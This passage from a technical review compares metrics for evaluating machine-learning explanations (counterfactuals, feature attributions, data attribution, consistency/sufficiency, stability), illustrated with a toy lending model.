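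Stefanowski argues that evaluators have no clear guidelines for choosing metrics beyond validity. Papers that introduce a new method generally show that it beats earlier ones on selected metrics, but many of the metrics contradict each other. With Stepka and Lango, he proposed collecting counterfactuals from several methods and discarding any that another "dominates" by being at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria are the number of changes and plausibility, neither (1,1,0) nor (1,1,1) dominates the other, so both remain. Their method then selects the counterfactual closest to an imaginary one with the best value on every criterion. Users don't have to state their preferences, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one extra change against a lack of similar cases in the data.

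Studies are also difficult to compare because researchers use different data, task models and metric definitions. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to hold these constant. It covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, of which 13 are for classification and five are for predicting numbers. Ten of the methods explain single predictions, and the other four look for changes that work for a group of inputs or for all inputs. The benchmark uses the same task models and data splits for every method, and measures validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. It can take account of which features a person can change, but it doesn't score actionability.

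No method was best overall. Among those that explain single predictions, most achieved perfect validity on the seven classification datasets Furman and colleagues show results for. CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals and DiCE changed the fewest features, but both did only moderately well on plausibility. PPCEF and CCHVAE were among the most plausible. A lender who wanted to give short advice would therefore choose a different method from one who wanted to give realistic advice.

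A method can also look better if it fails on the difficult inputs. AReS, which looks for changes that work across a whole dataset, had a validity of only 0.17 on census income data. When it succeeded, its counterfactuals were closer than those of the other global methods. T-CREx, which works on groups, also produced close and plausible counterfactuals but had a very low success rate.

This could happen with the lender. Four of its five refused applicants need one change to get approval, while (0,0,0) needs two. A method that always finds the smallest change averages 6/5 changes. A method that does the same for the other four applicants but finds nothing for (0,0,0) averages 1 across its successes, so it appears better on proximity although it helps fewer people. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing methods only on inputs where they all succeed and reporting failures separately.

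### Do people prefer counterfactuals with better scores?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic metrics with ratings from 167 people. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals for predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, with about 24 sets of ratings for each counterfactual. They said whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The comparison used the average of these five answers.

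Besides proximity and sparsity, the metrics included the distance to similar training data and the probability that two different classifiers assign to the desired class. The trust score, another of the metrics, compares a counterfactual's distance to its predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. Across all three datasets, only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings (0.31). The correlations for the other six metrics were below 0.1 in absolute value.

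The results also varied greatly between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity and two other metrics correlated negatively with several of the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there were none. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the scale wasn't reversed, the mushroom results mean that people preferred more and larger changes. The correlations are weak overall either way.

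Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the metrics. Random forests did best, but on average even they did worse than guessing the mean rating. This is limited evidence because each dataset had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, very few for fitting a model with up to seven inputs. With so few, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset.

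The choice of counterfactuals may also have weakened the correlations. They were all valid and came from one method, which already searches for counterfactuals that are close to the input and to typical members of the desired class. If few of them were bizarre or far from the input, participants had little opportunity to show that they dislike such explanations. The study is good evidence against using these metrics to predict which of several reasonable counterfactuals people will prefer, but the metrics could still be useful for filtering out terrible ones.

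One of the seven metrics uses attributions to score counterfactuals. It takes the features with the highest SHAP scores and calculates the share of their total score that belongs to features the counterfactual changes. Liedeker and colleagues call this "completeness", though the word has other meanings too. For applicant (1,1,0), whose SHAP scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the counterfactual (1,0,0) changes only debt and gets 1/2. The counterfactual (0,0,0) gets the maximum of 1 because it also changes income, although changing either feature would have been enough to change the outcome.

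### Influential training examples

Training examples are influential if the model would behave differently without them. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call methods that measure this "data attribution", because they give each training example a score. The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining. The evaluator removes one example z from the training data, trains the model again and records the change:

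influence of z on x = output for x with all the data − output for x without z

The lender in the running example follows a fixed rule and has no training data, so this example uses a different lender that learns from its records. It looks up past applicants with the same three facts, approves if most of them repaid, and refuses if it finds no match. Suppose it has two records of applicants with (1,1,0), and both repaid. If the evaluator removes either record, the lender still approves a new applicant with (1,1,0), so each record has an influence of 0. If the evaluator removes both, the lender refuses. Tests that remove one feature at a time miss the effect of redundant features in the same way, as the case of applicant (1,1,1) showed.

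*Under the Influence* (2026) describes missed group effects and the randomness of training as weaknesses of this approach. Two neural networks trained on the same data can differ because of their random initial parameters or the order of the training examples, and this difference may be larger than the effect of removing one example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore recommends averaging the effect over many training runs. This makes the test more reliable but requires more computation, and even retraining once per example is infeasible for a large language model.

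Researchers have developed several cheaper estimates. An influence function uses gradients, which describe how the model's error on an example would change if each parameter changed slightly. In the form given by Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, the score is:

influence ≈ gₓᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here gₓ and g_z are the gradients for the input x and the training example z, and H describes how the training error curves around the trained parameters. The formula estimates, without retraining, the effect of giving z slightly more weight. For large networks H is too big to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

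Ilyas and colleagues compute datamodels by training many models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear regression that predicts a model's output for x based on which examples were in its training subset. The regression's coefficients are the influence scores. TRAK, by Park and colleagues, needs far fewer trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites their finding that TRAK's scores are about as good as those of datamodels.

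Evaluators often test such estimates with the linear datamodeling score. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Choose random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it contains.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs for x.
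4. Repeat this for other inputs and average the correlations.

Suppose a method gives three training examples scores of 3, 1 and −1, and retraining on each pair gives these invented outputs:

| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 4 | 0.9 |
| First and third | 2 | 0.6 |
| Second and third | 0 | 0.7 |

The sums put the highest output first but reverse the other two, so the rank correlation is 0.5. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that one bad score can ruin the result. If the third example had a score of 10 instead of −1, the sums would be 4, 13 and 11, and the correlation would fall to −1.

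Removing a group of examples has a larger effect than removing a single example, so the results are less noisy. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets that each contain half of the training data for GPT-2, a small language model. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes training several models on each subset to reduce the noise further. But the linear datamodeling score assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. For the lender with two matching records, the leave-one-out scores sum to 0 whether a subset contains both records or neither, but removing both changes the decision from approval to refusal.

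How closely an estimate matches retraining depends partly on how much detail it keeps. Efficient versions of influence functions compress the gradients to save storage. Li and colleagues tested such versions on GPT-2 with the linear datamodeling score and found that they matched the retrained models substantially better when the compressed gradients kept more numbers. The trend suggested that keeping more numbers than existing methods can handle would improve the match further.

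Noise in the retraining can also cause a poor match, because even perfect estimates can't correlate perfectly with a noisy reference. *RL-IF* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, describes the effect of a single example as extremely small compared with the noise. It therefore adds a test that removes 4,096 examples at a time.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard search method that compares the words in two texts, does better than gradient-based influence methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. BM25 doesn't use the model being explained, so it would return the same documents for a model with random parameters.

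The conflict may arise because a document can state a fact without being one the model needed. If ten documents state the same fact, a text search can find all ten, but removing any one may have almost no effect. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* therefore trains models on invented facts, which the models can only have learned from known documents, and varies how many documents repeat each fact.

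### When a good explanation gets the worst score

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez explicitly include counterfactuals among the examples their metrics cover. However, non-representativeness penalises every example whose prediction differs from the one to be explained, and a counterfactual has to have a different prediction. For applicant (1,1,0), whom the lender approves, the scores are:

| Example | Lender's decision | Non-representativeness, target "approve" | Non-representativeness, target "refuse" |
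|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), a prototype of approval | approve | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,0), a valid counterfactual | refuse | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0,1), a failed counterfactual | approve | 0 | 1 |

If approval is the target, the valid counterfactual gets the worst possible score and the failed one gets the best. When there are only two possible decisions, non-representativeness then equals the share of valid counterfactuals, even though a lower score is supposed to be better. The evaluator can fix this by making refusal the target, but then the metric just measures validity, and prototypes of approval get the worst score.

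Changing the target wouldn't help with influential training examples. A record can influence an approval whether the past applicant repaid or defaulted, so neither prediction is the right target. The other metrics don't fit much better. An unusual or mislabelled record may be highly influential, and a low plausibility score wouldn't make it a worse explanation. Leave-one-out retraining also wouldn't be a sensible test of a prototype, because a typical example may have many near-duplicates in the data and so almost no influence of its own.

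ProtoScore assumes that prototypes represent the whole dataset, which prototypes close to the boundary between two predictions don't. It avoids part of the problem by excluding methods that place prototypes there. But many good counterfactuals would break the same assumption, because the smallest change that reverses a decision usually ends up just across that boundary.

Diversity seems to transfer better. The counterfactuals (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) differ in two facts and have a diversity of 1, as do the prototypes (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). In both cases, more diverse examples give the reader more information. But Liedeker and colleagues use "diversity" to mean how unrelated the features that a single counterfactual changes are to each other. Their formula compares pairs of changed features, so it isn't defined for (1,0,0), which changes only one. Two papers can therefore report the diversity of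 the same counterfactuals but measure different things.

### Scoring a method on what it optimises

Counterfactual methods tend to do well on the criteria they were built to optimise, such as proximity. Stefanowski finds this most evident in methods that search for the best value of a formula, since their designers write the criteria into the formula.

CEL measures plausibility with a normalising flow, a neural network that estimates how likely an input is under the data. PPCEF, which CEL co-authors Furman and Zięba developed with Stefanowski, also uses a normalising flow, so its high plausibility score is partly a sign that it achieved what it was built to do. CCHVAE scored highly as well, although it uses a different kind of network, so the choice of metric probably isn't the only reason for the high scores. A fairer comparison would add a plausibility metric that none of the methods optimises,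 such as the distance to the nearest real data points.

Tests of training-data influence can also favour some methods. One common test retrains the model without high-scoring training examples and measures how much its error on the input increases. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that influence functions directly target this increase, while its own method measures a loss of information, which is only indirectly related to it. The paper still includes the test because it has become standard. A lower score for the information-based method would not necessarily mean that it measures information loss poorly.

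A test can still be useful when it measures what the method was designed to estimate or optimize. An influence function estimates the effect of retraining without retraining the model, so comparing it with real retraining can show that the estimate is wrong. Datamodels are fitted to the results of retrained models, so the evaluator should test them on subsets that weren't used in the regression. However, if a method searches for the nearest valid counterfactual, measuring the distance only shows how well the search worked. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), it could return either (1,1,0) or (1,0,1). Both are valid and change one fact, so they get the same score, but only one is a change she can make this year.

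## Can one definition of faithfulness cover all three families?

Surrogates, attributions and examples have separate tests of faithfulness, and a good explanation can get the worst score on a metric designed for another kind. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore start with a definition meant to fit any explanation of a single prediction. They treat the explanation as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra" for a photograph that a classifier labels "savannah". If that explanation is faithful, the classifier should also label other photographs of zebras "savannah".

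### Consistency and sufficiency

The definition combines consistency and sufficiency, which differ in the inputs they compare. Let f be the task model and e(x) the explanation for input x:

consistency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ with e(x′) = e(x)

sufficiency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ to which e(x) applies

The inputs x′ come from the data the model handles in practice. Averaging over all x gives the consistency or sufficiency of the explanation method as a whole.

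Suppose the lender tells its three approved applicants that it approved them for their steady income, and gives the five refused applicants other reasons. It approved everyone who received the explanation "steady income", so consistency is 1 for these three. But the refused applicant (1,0,0) also has a steady income, so the explanation applies to four applicants. The lender approved three of those four, so sufficiency is 3/4.

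Dasgupta and colleagues also describe consistency as the success rate of a guesser who sees only the explanation. The guesser picks a random input with the same explanation and guesses the model's prediction for that input. A perfect score therefore requires only that the explanation reveals the prediction. If the lender's explanation were "we approved you" or "we refused you", its consistency would be 1.

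Neither measure requires altered inputs, which is an advantage over deletion tests, but both depend on who applies. If nobody with the facts (1,0,0) ever applied, the sufficiency of "steady income" would rise to 1. In an experiment with census data, Dasgupta and colleagues split people into two populations with different proportions of high earners. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule, had the highest consistency in one population (0.93), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.89).

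### When does an explanation apply to someone else?

To calculate sufficiency, an evaluator has to know which other inputs an explanation applies to. This is easy for what Dasgupta and colleagues call explicitly scoped rules, which describe a region of possible inputs. They count highlighted words as such rules, since anyone can check whether another text contains the same words.

Decision trees belong here too. The explanation for an input is the list of conditions on its path through the tree, so it applies to exactly the inputs that end in the same leaf. Consistency and sufficiency are then equal:

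score = 1 − sum over all leaves of (share of inputs in the leaf × Gini index of the leaf)

The Gini index of a leaf is the probability that two random inputs from it, drawn with replacement, get different predictions from the task model. As a tree, the surrogate "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" has three leaves. The lender refuses all four applicants without steady income and approves both applicants with steady income and low debt. The remaining leaf contains one approval and one refusal, so its Gini index is 1/2. It holds a quarter of the applicants, so the score is 1 − (1/4 × 1/2) = 7/8.

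This equals the surrogate's agreement rate, but the two measures can differ. The rule "Approve if A, otherwise refuse" also has an agreement rate of 7/8. One of its two leaves contains three approvals and one refusal, with a Gini index of 3/8, so the rule's score is 1 − 3/16 = 13/16.

Feature scores often have no stated region, so only consistency applies to them. Dasgupta and colleagues show that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed starting value, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. LIME has no such guarantee. If it describes a text only by the words it contains, two texts with the same words get the same scores, even if the model uses word order and classifies them differently.

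Gradients can also be inconsistent. For the weighted sum 2A + B + C, the gradient is 2, 1 and 1 for all eight applicants, so it doesn't distinguish approvals from refusals. Its consistency is (3/8)² + (5/8)² = 17/32, which is the probability that two random applicants get the same decision. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient describes a function only up to a constant, and that a complete explanation has to include the constant. If the lender added each applicant's total, consistency would be perfect, but only because the total already shows whether the applicant reached the 3 needed for approval.

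Example-based explanations need an extra assumption about which inputs they apply to. A prototype could apply to the inputs for which it is the nearest prototype, though a reader can check this only by seeing all the prototypes, or it could apply to every input within a chosen distance. For counterfactuals, Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the method returns the nearest input to x with a different prediction. Every input closer to x should then get the same prediction as x, and they treat those inputs as the explanation's scope.

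### Five scores for one approval

The following table shows the sufficiency of several explanations for applicant (1,1,0). A loan officer might express the counterfactual (1,0,0) as "low debt decides", but Dasgupta and colleagues don't use this interpretation.

| Explanation | Applies to | Approved | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule "A and B" | 2 applicants | 2 | 1 |
| Rule "A" | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
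| Prototype (1,1,1), up to one changed fact | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Counterfactual (1,0,0), as "low debt decides" | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Counterfactual (1,0,0), as the region closer to (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The counterfactual gets the lowest score when the evaluator turns it into "low debt decides", because the lender refuses two applicants who have low debt but no steady income. Yet the counterfactual shows only that low debt is necessary for this applicant, since the lender would refuse her without it if the rest of her application stayed the same. It doesn't imply that low debt is enough for approval, or that every applicant needs it, and the lender does approve (1,0,1). Sufficiency measures how well a condition guarantees a decision, so the conversion scores the counterfactual on what guarantees the decision instead of what would have changed it.

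The interpretation used by Dasgupta and colleagues avoids this mistake, but the perfect score for (1,0,0) means almost nothing. No other applicant is closer to (1,1,0) than (1,0,0) is, so the region contains only (1,1,0) herself. The counterfactual (0,0,0) changes two facts, so its region also includes the three applicants who differ from her in one. The lender refuses two of the four applicants in this region, so sufficiency falls to 1/2. The counterfactual (0,0,0) scores lower because closer counterfactuals exist. This is useful to know, but proximity measures it more directly.

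An evaluator could also convert the attribution 1/2, 1/2, 0 by treating its top features as a rule. With the top two features, the rule is "A and B" and sufficiency is 1. With only the top one, the evaluator must break the tie between steady income and low debt, and sufficiency is 3/4 or 1/2. The same attribution can therefore score 1, 3/4 or 1/2, depending on choices that aren't part of it.

### Estimating the scores from data

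With a real model, an evaluator has to estimate consistency and sufficiency from a sample of n inputs. Let Nᵢ be the number of sampled inputs to which the explanation of input i applies, and Mᵢ the number of those with the same prediction as input i. The estimate used by Dasgupta and colleagues is:

estimate = average over all i of (Mᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1), or 0 for an input with Nᵢ = 1

In the consistency estimate, Nᵢ counts the inputs that received the same explanation as input i. Subtracting 1 removes input i, which always matches itself. If the sample contains each of the eight applicants once, the contribution of (1,1,0) with the rule "A" is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 2/3. The true value is 3/4, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

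Explanations that occur only once are a bigger problem, because there is nothing to compare them with. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most:

4/n + (sum over all explanations π of p(π) × e^(−(n − 1) q(π)))²

Here p(π) is the share of inputs that receive explanation π, and q(π) is the share it applies to. The second term is large when many explanations are rare. In the worst case, every input has its own explanation, and no finite sample is enough to distinguish a perfectly faithful method from one whose consistency and sufficiency are both 0.5.

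Their experiment with movie reviews shows the effect. They trained a linear model to recognise positive and negative reviews and compared four ways of highlighting words:

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0 | 0 |

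The first three results are in a sensible order. The last row is wrong. Highlighting the whole review completely determines the prediction, so its true score is 1, but the estimator returns 0 because no two reviews are the same. Here the error penalises a useless explanation, but it also penalises good explanations that are detailed. When Dasgupta and colleagues used each decision tree as its own explanation, the true score was always 1, yet the estimate for a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples to reach 0.9.

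SHAP is affected most, because two inputs rarely get identical scores. Its true consistency is 1, but the estimates on six datasets were between 0 and 0.03. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore simplified the scores before comparing them. On the census data, the estimate rose from 0.02 to 0.11 with one form of rounding and to 0.95 with a coarser one. Keeping only the sign of each score gave 0.68, and keeping only the ranking gave 0.15. No simplification was best on every dataset.

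This weakens the comparison between Anchors and SHAP on the two populations. Consistency is a probability for both methods, but the SHAP result depends heavily on the rounding, and Anchors' rules need none. With a different rounding, SHAP might have done worse than Anchors on both populations.

### Consistency by construction

*DISCRET* uses consistency to argue for a model whose explanations are part of how it makes predictions. The model estimates how much a treatment would help a person. It generates a rule that describes the person, then retrieves everyone in a database who satisfies the rule. Its estimate is the average outcome of the treated people in this group minus the average outcome of the untreated people.

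Two people with the same rule get the same group and therefore the same estimate, so the method is consistent by design. The estimate may still be wrong, because the group may differ from the person in ways the rule leaves out. The method may also fail sufficiency, because a second person may satisfy the first person's rule but receive a different rule, and with it a different estimate.

Consistency is easier to use across families than sufficiency because it needs only a way to tell whether two explanations are the same or similar. But the evaluator learns nothing from it about people who fit an explanation and received a different one, such as applicant (1,0,0), who has a steady income.

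### A common unit for highlighted text

A narrower framework avoids some of these problems by comparing only explanations that highlight parts of the input text. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three types, which give scores to single tokens (words or parts of words), pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer phrases called spans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates them with a claim that a model checks against evidence. A token explanation might highlight "California", a token pair might link "USA" with "California", and a span pair might link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

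Sun and colleagues adapt tests of four properties: faithfulness, agreement with human annotations, complexity, and simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the model's output with the explanation's help. The main obstacle is that a single span pair contains many tokens, so they count the distinct tokens in the top span pairs and then take enough single tokens or token pairs to reach the same number.

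They test faithfulness by removing the highlighted tokens and checking whether the prediction changes. They also keep only the highlighted tokens and check whether the prediction stays the same. They call this second test "sufficiency", but Dasgupta and colleagues use the word for a different measure. If the explanation for (1,1,0) is "A" and the evaluator sets the other facts to 0, the result is (1,0,0), which the lender refuses. The explanation fails this test completely, although its sufficiency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it is 3/4.

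Sun and colleagues used the language models BERT and BART on two tasks, checking claims against evidence and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They applied three attribution techniques to each combination of model and task, which made 12 comparisons. When they removed the highlighted tokens, single tokens did best in seven comparisons and token pairs in five. When they kept only the highlighted tokens, span pairs did best in seven and single tokens in three. They credit the span pairs' result to the coherence of whole phrases. The result may be partly an effect of the test, because a few complete phrases resemble normal text more than scattered words do.

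Span pairs and token pairs also matched human annotations better than single tokens did, but span pairs did worst when Sun and colleagues removed the highlighted tokens. So the explanations that looked most reasonable to people were not the most faithful by every test.

The comparison works because all three forms select parts of the input, but it loses what makes the pairs different. Suppose one explanation for (1,1,0) highlights steady income and low debt separately, and another links them as a pair. Only the second shows that the two facts work together. When the evaluator removes or keeps the features, it treats both explanations as the set {A, B}, so they get the same result. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they flatten the pairs this way. A surrogate would lose even more, because it also contains predictions for other inputs.

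### Different criteria for the same claim?

Even within attribution, faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four yes-or-no features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions:

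| Scores for the four features | Average squared error (lower is better) | Output with only the top two features (higher is better) | Output without the top two (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The squared error compares each score with the effect of removing that feature alone. Each attribution does better on one criterion, although the model and the input are the same and the evaluator has made no measurement errors.

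Shanklin and colleagues show that these three criteria and five others fit one general form. In this form, the evaluator chooses which inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Some criteria require scores to match changes in the output. Others require that disturbing the important features changes the output, or that those features are enough to maintain it.

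Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a requirement for all three families, but an incomplete one. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of scores can be read as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, as a ranking, or as a choice of the most important features. The evaluator has to settle which reading applies before a test can show whether the explanation is correct.

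They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice has to state the principal reasons accurately, but the rules don't prescribe one method for selecting them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Baseline Shapley. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only if both are present. Late payments and recent credit checks raise it separately:

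| Possible reason for refusal | Shapley score | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

If the lender used the Shapley scores to choose two reasons for the notice, it would list late payments and credit checks. But the applicant could reduce her risk score more by using less of her available credit. The notice would also give her no reason to check whether the lender had recorded her credit use correctly.

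The Shapley scores divide responsibility for the result, while the last column shows the effect of a single change, as a counterfactual would. Both columns are correct, but testing single changes isn't a general solution either, because it misses redundant factors, as removing one feature at a time did for applicant (1,1,1).

Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis to feature scores and selected features, and suggest that something similar may be possible for counterfactuals. If so, evaluators could use their general form to see which decisions they have to make for each family. The resulting scores still wouldn't be comparable, since the general form doesn't make even two attribution metrics comparable.

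### Testing the metrics themselves

Disagreements like these raise the question of which metrics can recognise a faithful explanation at all. One way to find out is to collect pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful, and count how often a metric gives it the higher score:

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the more faithful explanation scores higher

Chan and colleagues introduced this measure for attributions and used random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Random text would be an implausible verbal explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit the task model instead and call their version causal diagnosticity. For example, they edit one copy of a language model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but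 "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two language models. Some metrics evaluate explanations that follow an answer, and others evaluate a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. No metric was significantly better than chance in every test. The most reliable one rewords the chain of thought and checks whether the answer stays the same. Its diagnosticity was above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, but the difference was significant in only five, and it never exceeded 0.61.

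Some of the low scores are misleading. One metric had a diagnosticity of 0 in every test, but it only passes or fails each explanation. If both explanations in a pair pass, the tie counts against the metric, so 0.5 isn't a fair baseline. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced pass or fail with a continuous score in another metric, its diagnosticity on one task rose from 0.008 to 0.824. The edits may also have failed in the analogy task, where the edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs.

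Sun trains language models to do better on one faithfulness metric for chains of thought and checks whether their scores on the others improve too. The gains don't consistently carry over. Sun concludes that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

### What a shared definition misses

These experiments concern explanations in words, but the lender can provide similar pairs for all three families. In each row of the following table, the first explanation is better than the second:

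| Better explanation | Worse explanation | Shared metric | The family's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" | The same tree with all its answers reversed | Consistency: 7/8 for both | Agreement rate: 7/8 and 1/8 |
| Shapley scores for every applicant | A score of 1 for credit history if approved, otherwise only zeros | Consistency: 1 for both | Removing the top feature of (1,1,0): refusal and approval |
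| Counterfactual (1,0,0) for (1,1,0) | Failed counterfactual (1,1,1), which the lender also approves | Sufficiency: 1 for both | Validity: yes and no |

The shared metrics give both explanations in each pair the same score, so their diagnosticity on these pairs is 0, while each family's own test identifies the better explanation. The scores are equal because consistency and sufficiency use explanations only to sort applicants into groups, then measure the task model's decisions within each group. They don't check the surrogate's answers, which feature gets the credit, or the decision for the changed applicant.

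The comparison is slightly unfair to Dasgupta and colleagues, who define a counterfactual as an input with a different prediction, so one that left the prediction unchanged wouldn't qualify. They also treat the path through a tree, not the answer at the end, as the explanation. But an applicant who reads the reversed surrogate would see its answers and believe them. An evaluator who used only consistency would have to check these other parts separately, with different checks for each family.

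The shared metrics are still worth using because people tend to generalise from explanations, whatever form they take. If the lender tells an applicant that it approved her for her steady income, her neighbour with the same income may expect approval too. Sufficiency measures how often people like the neighbour would be right, which deletion tests on the applicant's own data don't measure. Sufficiency is most useful when the lender states whom the explanation applies to, because otherwise the evaluator has to guess what the neighbour will conclude.

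## Do stability and randomisation tests carry over?

To calculate consistency, an evaluator only has to know whether two explanations are the same. If the evaluator can also measure how far apart they are, three more tests become possible. In each of them, the evaluator changes something, generates the explanation again and measures the distance D between the old explanation and the new one. With e(f, x) as the explanation for input x and task model f, the tests are:

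| Test | What the evaluator changes | Distance | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The input, slightly | D(e(f, x), e(f, x′)) | Small |
| Repeatability | The random seed or the settings of the explanation method | D(e₁(f, x), e₂(f, x)) | Small |
| Randomisation | The model's parameters or training labels | D(e(f, x), e(fᵣ, x)) | Large |

Here x′ is an input close to x, e₁ and e₂ are two runs of the explanation method, and fᵣ is the randomised model. The procedure is the same for scores, rules and examples, but each family needs its own D.

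### One new fact, three distances

Suppose applicant (1,1,0) builds up a long credit history and becomes (1,1,1). The lender approves her both times.

| Explanation | For (1,1,0) | For (1,1,1) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3 (sum of absolute differences) |
| Rule from the surrogate | A and B | A and B | 0 (changed conditions) |
| Counterfactual | (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) | 3 (changed facts) |

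Which explanation seems less stable depends on the units of the lender's scores. The counterfactual moves by 3 and the attribution by 2/3, so the counterfactual seems less stable. If the lender reported its scores as percentages, the attribution would move by 67 and the order would reverse.

The distance between counterfactuals also depends on an arbitrary choice. For (1,1,0), the counterfactual (0,1,0) is as close as (1,0,0), and if the method had returned it, the distance to (0,1,1) would be 1. The evaluator could also compare the changes the counterfactuals make instead of the applicants they describe. That distance is 2 for (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), because one removes low debt and the other steady income, and 0 for (0,1,0) and (0,1,1), because both remove only steady income.

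Rules have a similar problem, because differently worded rules can make identical decisions. A global surrogate also can't change when only the applicant does, because it is the same for everyone. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a solution by Lakkaraju and colleagues, who fit a second surrogate to slightly altered data and compare the two, for instance by their coefficients if both are linear models.

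### Can evaluators remove the units?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a common normalisation, which divides the distance between the explanations by the distance between the inputs. This makes large and small input changes comparable, but the result still depends on the explanation's unit. In the lending example, only one fact changes, so dividing leaves the three distances at 2/3, 0 and 3.

Comparing the distance with that between random explanations of the same type does remove the unit:

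relative distance = D(e(f, x), e(f, x′)) / average D between random explanations

A relative distance of 1 means that the explanation moved as far as chance would predict, but the evaluator has to decide what counts as a random explanation. One option is to use the scores of two different applicants picked at random. The average distance between them is 13/21, so the attribution has a relative distance of 14/13, or about 1.08. Another option is to shuffle the scores of (1,1,1) among the three features. The average distance from (1/2, 1/2, 0) is then 8/9, and the relative distance is 3/4. Depending on this choice, the attribution is either slightly less stable than chance or clearly more stable.

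For the counterfactual, two different applicants picked at random differ in 12/7 facts on average, which gives a relative distance of 7/4. If the method had returned (0,1,0) for the first applicant, the relative distance would be 7/12, lower than either result for the attribution. The results are now on a common scale, but their ranking still depends on how the counterfactual method breaks a tie.

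### Why does stability alone prove little?

An explanation that always gives steady income a score of 1 and the other features 0 is perfectly stable, whatever the lender does. A faithful explanation can also score badly on stability, because it has to change where the model's behaviour changes. For example, if applicant (1,1,0) takes on debt, her Shapley scores correctly fall to zero, a distance of 1 from her original scores, because the lender now refuses her.

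Some metrics therefore compare only neighbours with the same prediction. The explanation for (1,1,0) differs from those of the three applicants who differ in one fact by 8/9 on average and by 1 at most. Only one of those applicants, (1,1,1), is also approved, and the distance to that explanation is 2/3. Agarwal and colleagues also divide the change in the explanation by the distance between the model's internal activations, so an explanation can change more without being scored as less stable if the model processes the two inputs differently.

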